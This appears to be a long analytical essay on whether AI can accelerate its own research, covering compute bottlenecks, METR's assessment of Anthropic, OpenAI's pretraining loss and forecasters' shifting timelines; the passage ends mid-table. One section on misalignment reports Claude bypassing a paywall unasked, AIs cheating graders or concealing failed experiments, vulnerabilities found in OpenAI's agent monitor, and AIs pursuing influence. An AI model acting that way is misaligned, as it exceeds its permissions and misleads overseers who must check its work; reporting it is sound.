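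The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this response and equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). There is a ceiling when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, but not when σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways, first using total research compute, then using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

| Data used | σ from total research compute | σ from large experiments |
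|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with a different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the main results, researchers and chips replace each other easily when compute is measured as a total, but hardly at all when it is measured by the number of large experiments it can run. (The estimate of σ for large experiments is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) The price of a given amount of compute fell, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without large experiments.

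Whitfill and Wu write that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it. This version accounts for better software, which lets researchers do more with the same compute each year. The effective price of compute therefore fell even faster than chip prices, and the companies' response looks weaker relative to that larger drop. An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times the starting speed with equal weights, or 30 times if compute has a weight of two thirds. The margin of error also includes 1, where there is no ceiling.

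The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this in effect assumes the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong. Yet accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if total compute were the right measure.

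### Do experiments have to be large?

Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He mainly argues that better software reduces the compute needed for the experiments that researchers rely on. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and the number of experiments would then both grow during a takeoff, even with a fixed stock of chips.

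A sceptic can answer that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better leading model, and testing ideas at close to that model's size still takes the same share of its chips. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to predict the results of large experiments from smaller and smaller ones. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run considerably fewer experiments at close to the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago. Progress has not slowed down over that period, as it should have if it depended on the number of such experiments.

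The historical reply is a strong argument against the most extreme estimates, in which extra labour is useless without more large experiments. It doesn't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew enormously in those ten years. Researchers could therefore run many more small and medium-sized experiments as the largest ones became scarcer. In a software-only takeoff, they could run additional experiments only with computing power freed up by better software.

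Small experiments are also a poor way to find some of the most valuable improvements. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) examines whether rapid advances in algorithms could produce the takeoff in *AI 2027*. It summarizes research by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, which suggests that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Automated researchers with small budgets could therefore overlook an improvement as important as the Transformer because its advantage would be too small to notice in their experiments. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses this problem.

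In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees with Erdil that scale-dependent improvements make an explosion less likely and can inflate measurements of software progress. But he thinks the error is small for AI companies, because he guesses that they measure their progress every few months, too short a time for their models to grow much. This is a reasonable defence of the companies' own measurements, but it is less help with published estimates that compare models many years apart, or with the difficulty of finding scale-dependent improvements through small experiments.

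Davidson also doubts that data from manufacturing apply to AI research. He says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, but often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An automated takeoff would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

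These are good reasons to distrust the low figures, but they don't provide a better estimate. Davidson got his own range, between −0.2 and 0, by considering how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress. He finds a ceiling of ten times implausible and has some doubt about any ceiling below 30. He converted that ceiling into a value of ρ using equal weights. If compute instead has a weight of two thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. His estimate is therefore a judgement about how much good researchers can do with limited chips, which is what he and Erdil disagree about.

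Davidson and Erdil are closer on the overall odds than their arguments suggest. Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that software would improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. If software efficiency normally triples each year, this is about ten and a half years of progress. Erdil gave a 10% chance that progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months within the next decade. The two scenarios involve about the same speed, though Davidson's has to last longer and has no deadline. Davidson wasn't sure that he disagreed with Epoch's researchers in their overall conclusion, and Erdil called his own arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong".

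### Experiments on the bottleneck itself

Ho and Whitfill proposed measuring the bottleneck directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. Inside companies, the best researchers systematically get the most chips, and random budgets would avoid this. Other experiments could test whether methods found in small training runs also work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials to estimate how well labour can replace compute.

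To answer Erdil's objections, such a trial would need to cut some researchers' compute budgets by a factor of 30 or more and prevent them from borrowing results from people with more chips. It would also need at least three budget levels, because two can show that compute matters but not whether losing it hurts more as it becomes scarcer, as it would if ρ were negative. Very few organisations could carry out the last step, which is to test whether a method works at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this takes as much compute as a leading company's training run.

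AI companies may already have some of the evidence. Besiroglu said in 2025 that some of them had several teams working on the main stage of training, with different numbers of people and chips, but that none had published the results. He wanted to see the results but didn't expect them to change his mind much. Giving a huge team hardly any chips is wasteful, so companies rarely create the kind of imbalance that a software-only takeoff would involve. In November 2026, Davidson was still asking AI companies to publish data on algorithmic progress.

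Ho and Whitfill also asked how much software progress comes from better training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, answered this experimentally in 2026 by comparing public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, using between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 worth of computing. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, than better architectures did.

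Ho and Whitfill had written that a result like this could make a software explosion less likely. Patel was more optimistic about automation, because the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to produce synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other field, so automated researchers might be able to do it too. But generating synthetic text and training models to test new filters both take chips, so progress on data could run into the same shortage.

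## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what does that show?

In April 2025 Erdil doubted that AI had sped up AI research much. Outsiders had little evidence either way, because AI companies kept most of the relevant data on staff, experiments and unreleased models private. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of that data, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published their own figures.

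### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined training compute, staff numbers, survey answers and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but they did not test those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its AI.

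Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. A model that goes from solving 80% of a benchmark to 90% may have improved a little or a lot, depending on how much harder the additional tasks are. Under other assumptions, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about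 equally well.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sees two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

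METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

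Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check that finding, which bears directly on Erdil's argument about experimental compute. The public index alone is consistent with almost no acceleration, so anyone who accepts the doubling has to trust METR's judgement of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

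Anthropic's own public estimate in August had been slightly lower: AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of that document, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

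### Code, research tasks and staff polls

Anthropic has also reported increases much larger than a doubling. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings from its own models.

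The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so the amount of useful code would only double. A much larger rise means that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that engineers are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used an earlier eightfold rise in Anthropic's code to estimate how much faster its researchers had become, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One participant in the discussion of his model suggested that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas while finding good ones only about as often as before.

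Anthropic's staff also estimated their own speedup in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system. In October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even an accurate answer would not measure how much faster the company improves its models, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

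### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if there were four equally likely options.

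*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss that developers minimise in pretraining, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%.

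This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The later acceleration is therefore measured against a period when pretraining had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz also mentions that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may be a problem. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

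The bend in the curve also has a plausible explanation that involves little help from AI. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), notes in *gw's Shortform* that the bend coincides with a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those years. Once it solved those problems, it could apply two years of human ideas at once and use chips it had already accumulated.

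Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index and another broad capability measure don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a change in the base model need not produce an equal change in what the finished model can do. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, but it is weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from AI.

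### How a doubling became 1.7

Lifland and colleagues wanted to isolate the part of Anthropic's acceleration that came from AI, and estimated it at 1.7. Applying METR's 80% to the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Counting 80% of the additional progress instead would give 1.8. The choice of percentage matters less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If Anthropic were progressing at 1.3 times its old rate, the same calculation would give an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2, and at three times its old rate, 2.4.

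Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than raising staff productivity 1.7-fold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps, using METR's doubling.

1. Effective compute grows because companies use more training compute and because software improves. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all the additional progress. Doubling the total then requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The range corresponds to software providing between two thirds and half of the earlier growth.
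2. Software research needs experimental compute as well as labour. If the two are equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, keeping it up might take a tenfold increase in labour.

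By the same reasoning, for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. That would take four to six times the labour, even before ideas become harder to find. Making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up software research by a factor of √1.7, or about 1.3, and overall progress by only 15 to 20%.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, found that a tenfold increase in labour was surprisingly close to the twelvefold average from the staff polls. Both numbers are rough, because the polls are informal and the tenfold estimate depends on how much labour matters compared with chips.

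This also helps explain why the AI Futures Project was so surprised. In August, even its most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In that forecast, the Automated Coder was still more than a year away, so few simulated companies would have been getting that much work out of AI. Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's settings and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

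When an observation looks this unlikely, either the model or the observation may be wrong. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the August forecast would not look bad. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model and moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027.

### The contribution of experimental compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute may also have grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for testing their ideas becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more. The calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

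labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If experimental compute stayed on its old path, labour would have had to grow by an additional factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. If experimental compute and labour grew by the same additional factor, that factor would have had to be 2.5. In this second case, labour would account for 55% of the acceleration in software on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below one half.

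AI could still have caused the whole acceleration if the company bought chips because AI had made them more useful. That is a reasonable account of Anthropic's year, but it doesn't support the case for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. In the example, without the additional chips, 2.5 times the labour would have made software improve only about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli's argument starts from an incentive, whereas the best evidence would be a record of how much compute Anthropic's researchers actually used.

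### The conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo

The *AI 2027* team regards the acceleration as the start of the scenario's feedback loop. They calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 is five months ahead of the scenario. Later that month, Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate once that happened, probably by a lot.

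Erdil still thought the evidence too weak for high confidence in a software-only singularity, and he can hold this view even if he accepts METR's estimate in full. Such a takeoff would require many successive tenfold gains on the same chips. Anthropic's acceleration was about twofold, lasted about a year, and happened while the company's supply of chips was growing. It is evidence that AI can do much of the labour in AI research, but only weak evidence about how much progress that labour can produce without more chips.

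The conversation with Patel also covered whether AI research is verifiable, which matters because reinforcement learning depends on good grading. Much of AI research is easy to grade, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. But they also have to decide which method deserves a large training run, and they may not learn for months whether they chose well. Even then, the result may not show whether another method would have worked better.

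If most AI research is verifiable, developers can train AI to do it much as they trained AI to write code. So far, models seem to be improving on well-specified tasks, which METR's doubling measures, but they still did badly when METR tested their research judgement. Models may not need excellent judgement if they can try many ideas, but each trial uses some of the experimental compute that Erdil expects to run short.

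Another subject was whether misalignment would slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An AI that cheats on a grader or conceals a failed experiment is a worse researcher than its benchmark scores suggest. The company using it then has to spend time checking more of its work or restricting what it can do. Problems of this kind already occur. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude bypassed a paywall to obtain vote counts during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, without anyone asking it to. METR and Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

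These problems would slow progress only if they made the research worse or the company responded to them. An AI with goals its developers never intended could still do excellent research, perhaps because that helped it gain influence. A company in a hurry might also accept the risk and skip the checks. Anthropic's models sped up its research despite their flaws, so misalignment has not prevented an acceleration so far. It might become a greater obstacle once people can no longer check most of the work.

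### Predictions for 2027

The data so far fit at least three explanations. AI and new training methods may have produced a one-time gain, growing compute may be sustaining the higher speed, or each advance in AI may have begun to speed up the next. The recent trend in Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. We can use these rates to make a rough prediction for each explanation.

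| Explanation | Anthropic's index in 2027 | Effect of slower growth in experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | Growth falls back towards 15 points a year | Little change beyond the usual effect of compute |
| Speed-up fed by compute | Growth stays near 29 points while compute grows quickly | Growth falls |
| Self-sustaining loop | Growth rises well above 29 points | Growth keeps rising, perhaps less steeply |

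AI progress has sped up sharply before without the acceleration becoming a runaway one. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Nobody attributes that acceleration mainly to AI doing the research. Epoch AI also compared four measures and found that progress sped up on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. One explanation is that WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. A new method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress on some tasks and leave others almost unaffected.

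A one-time gain fits OpenAI's loss curve well but Anthropic's index less well. Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing a single jump when the company introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz notes that the internal models make this reading hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matches the data quite well. In that case, part of the doubling would be temporary, but a substantial acceleration would last.

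Growing compute is harder to distinguish from a self-sustaining loop. Because ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress at twice its old rate. Steady growth of 29 points in 2027 would therefore suggest that AI was becoming more useful to researchers, but not that a loop had begun. A loop should produce a rising rate of progress that additional chips can't explain. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, it would also require each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%, compared with the 9% they estimated. Lifland and colleagues think each additional point has recently had a larger effect than the last.

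Models are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the index could miss a real acceleration. Pretraining loss avoids this problem, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve in December. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, points out that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. Slower improvement in one company's loss could mean that it had moved its researchers and chips to later stages of training. Telling the explanations apart will therefore also require figures on experimental compute and algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted its algorithmic progress estimates from METR's assessment.

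## How have the two sides' forecasts moved, and which predictions held up?

Since 2023, Erdil has moved his forecast for automating remote work more than twenty years earlier. Kokotajlo first forecast 2027, then moved his date a few years later, and has now returned to a date close to 2027. The table lists the main forecasts and the event each one was about, and adds the calendar year where a forecaster gave a number of years.

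| Date | Forecaster | Target | Median or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI could do 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely | 4 years (2027) |
| Nov 2023 | Cotra | Same | 13 years (2036) |
| Nov 2023 | Erdil | Same | 40 years (2063) |
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | Complete automation of jobs that could be remote | 30 years (2055) |
| Mar 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years running | 10–15 years (2035–2040) |
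| Mar 2025 | Erdil | Same | About 35 years (2060) |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | AI could do every remote task | 2045, with 30% within ten years |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | Software progress ten times faster for some months, with little growth in chips, within a decade | 10% |
| Apr 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | Late 2029; early 2032 |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |
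| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland | Automated Coder | Nov 2027; Jan 2029; Jan 2030 |
| 2026 | Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | In 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% |
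| Nov 2026 | Erdil | Same | 10–20% |
| Nov 2026 | Erdil | "Full automation" | 2040 |

Erdil's last two medians may describe different events. He gave 2045 for every task that a person could do remotely, but the "full automation" that Patel reports for 2040 may include physical work. AI that can do all work can also do all remote work, so either way his median for remote work is now 2040 or earlier.

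The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's medians has shrunk from 36 years to little more than a decade, but the ratio between how far off the two dates are has hardly changed. In 2023, Erdil's date was ten times as far off as Kokotajlo's. Erdil's current date, 2040, is still roughly ten times as far off as Kokotajlo's, the end of 2027.

Their odds on an early arrival have converged more clearly. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and Erdil gave 6%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 16. Their odds of superhuman AI before 2029 differ by a factor of between four and nine, if Kokotajlo's figure is only slightly above 50%.

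Current views at Epoch are not necessarily close to Erdil's either. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, the speakers project economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. They joke that economists will call this insane and AI people will call it insanely low. Barnett, by his own account the most aggressive forecaster on Epoch's staff, had not expected 5% growth before 2035. One speaker also said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, within five years. A proof made with AI came in November 2026.

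### Where 4 years and 40 years came from

In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo and Cotra estimated how much training compute an AI would need to do remote jobs, and when developers would have that much. Kokotajlo's compute estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower. He expected that after a few years of tinkering, a model could learn mostly from short tasks and need only a little training on long ones.

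Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would get there within three or four years, while companies could still scale up by spending more money. After that, bigger training runs would require more data centres and chip factories, which take longer to build. She also doubted that AI would become useful as soon as it became impressive, because products built on language models had arrived about two years later than she had expected in 2020.

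Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo said he could easily imagine AI automating remote work by 2025, so he doubled the time and got 2027. He thought the tendency of projects to overrun applies to plans with many steps, and isn't a reason to halve the slope of a well-established trend. Cotra and Erdil thought his timetable left very little room for things to go wrong.

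Erdil started from the same kind of model but gave it only a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, he would have agreed with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. A simple calculation shows how this can produce a median of 40 years. Suppose the compute model gives an 80% chance of success within 40 years, and the alternative gives 20%. Then

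0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

He also gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance of more than 175. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300, Erdil said he was essentially giving the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. His 40-year forecast therefore reflected his distrust of the model more than an estimate of the remaining work. Each year that scaling kept producing new abilities gave him a reason to bring the date forward.

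### Erdil moves earlier

He cut his forecast from 40 years to 30 in a comment on *AI Timelines*, written more than a year later when readers reviewed the dialogue. AI's abilities in maths and AI companies' revenue had grown two or three times as fast as he had expected. But he thought agency and coherence over long tasks had improved at about the expected rate, so he shortened his forecast by only a quarter.

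He repeated the figure of 30 years on Epoch's podcast in March 2025, but by April his figure was 20. Events are unlikely to explain a ten-year change in about a month. The podcast may have come out some time after it was recorded, and in the April essay he worked from revenue and chips instead of revising the old number. Each of his medians is best treated as uncertain by about a decade.

On the podcast, Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way" if every revision made his timelines shorter. Someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to think there was a bias. Before he studied AI, he might have said that economic growth of 30% a year was 200 years away. Barnett had once expected it late in the 21st century, so both had shortened their timelines.

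The objection has become stronger, because Erdil's median forecast has moved from 2063 to 2055, then 2045 and now 2040. Three moves in the same direction would happen one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of bias. It is more worrying that he underestimated revenue even after correcting for such a bias. In March 2025 he expected the leading AI companies to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in 2028 or 2029, and one of them passed the lower figure in 2026.

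Cotra had also shortened her forecast by early 2025. Greenblatt put his own at about seven years, roughly the geometric mean of Kokotajlo's four years and Cotra's original 13, and Cotra said hers was now similar. AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, though she still had no agent good enough to do her shopping.

### The AI 2027 team moves later, then earlier

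Lifland told AXRP that when Kokotajlo and his colleagues began writing the scenario, its dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast. By the time they published it in April 2025, 2027 was the year they considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note saying so to *AI 2027* that November to prevent misunderstandings.

Their forecasts kept moving later during 2025. A new simulation they published in December corrected errors in the old one and estimated that AI would speed up research less. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. He expected superintelligence about a year later, which would put the automation of all remote work around 2030.

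In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, after METR revised its time-horizon measurements and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

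The best 80% horizon reached about 3 hours that April, compared with about 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 3 hours | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |
| 1 working year | 9.4 | 52 months | 38 months |

The faster doubling moves the date 16 months earlier, and the lower target moves it another 6. Kokotajlo's model gives earlier dates than this steady curve because its doublings get shorter. Besides the model, he and his colleagues mention that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, and that some researchers they respect at AI companies continued to expect automated research even sooner.

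The August update changed the dates less than it changed the reasons for them. Its preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady pace until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the final uplift at 20:

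log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier, probably in part because the full model also lets AI speed up its own development.

Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The same formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4, a modest range for such different measurements. The doubling time matters about as much. Anthropic's surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after correcting for one unusually capable model.

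The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, even if companies went as fast as they could. The later date is decades after Erdil's current median for full automation.

### The jump in November

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland's group tried several ways to estimate an arrival date from the new evidence.

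| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
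| Keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

They also used a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. This isn't evidence against Erdil's view, because he disputes that such a singularity will happen.

The first four methods ignore further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. But employees may overstate how much AI helps them. The fifth method accounts for acceleration but keeps only futures that were very unlikely under the August model. Its date moves later if the simulated futures also have to match a speed-up of just 1.2 in May.

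The agreement between the methods provides limited reassurance, because they depend heavily on information about one company, Anthropic. That evidence moved a forecast by more than a year in one autumn, and the forecast could move back if Anthropic's progress slows in 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

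### The predictions of 2023

In the dialogue, Erdil described a typical future in which AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, within five years, and individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year within ten. AI models reached gold-medal standard less than two years later, in July 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning at more than twice the rate Erdil had predicted for 2033.

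In the same future, AI could pass for a person in casual conversation but could not take over an ordinary job. It would help engineers, but would still lose its way in long chains of reasoning, struggle to debug complex code and have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. Models have since largely overcome the first two of these weaknesses in work of moderate length. The predictions about ordinary jobs and research intuitions match the evidence of late 2026, when no model met Epoch's standard for an employee and METR found none of the models' designs for new tests useful. So Erdil was wrong about the pace of impressive achievements and commercial growth, but has so far been right that they would come before AI could replace employees.

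Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario that ended in superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, and asked the others how each stage would change their forecasts. The scenario was a thought experiment, set about a year ahead of his median forecast. The percentages are the probability each person gave to AGI by 2027 if that stage happened on time.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
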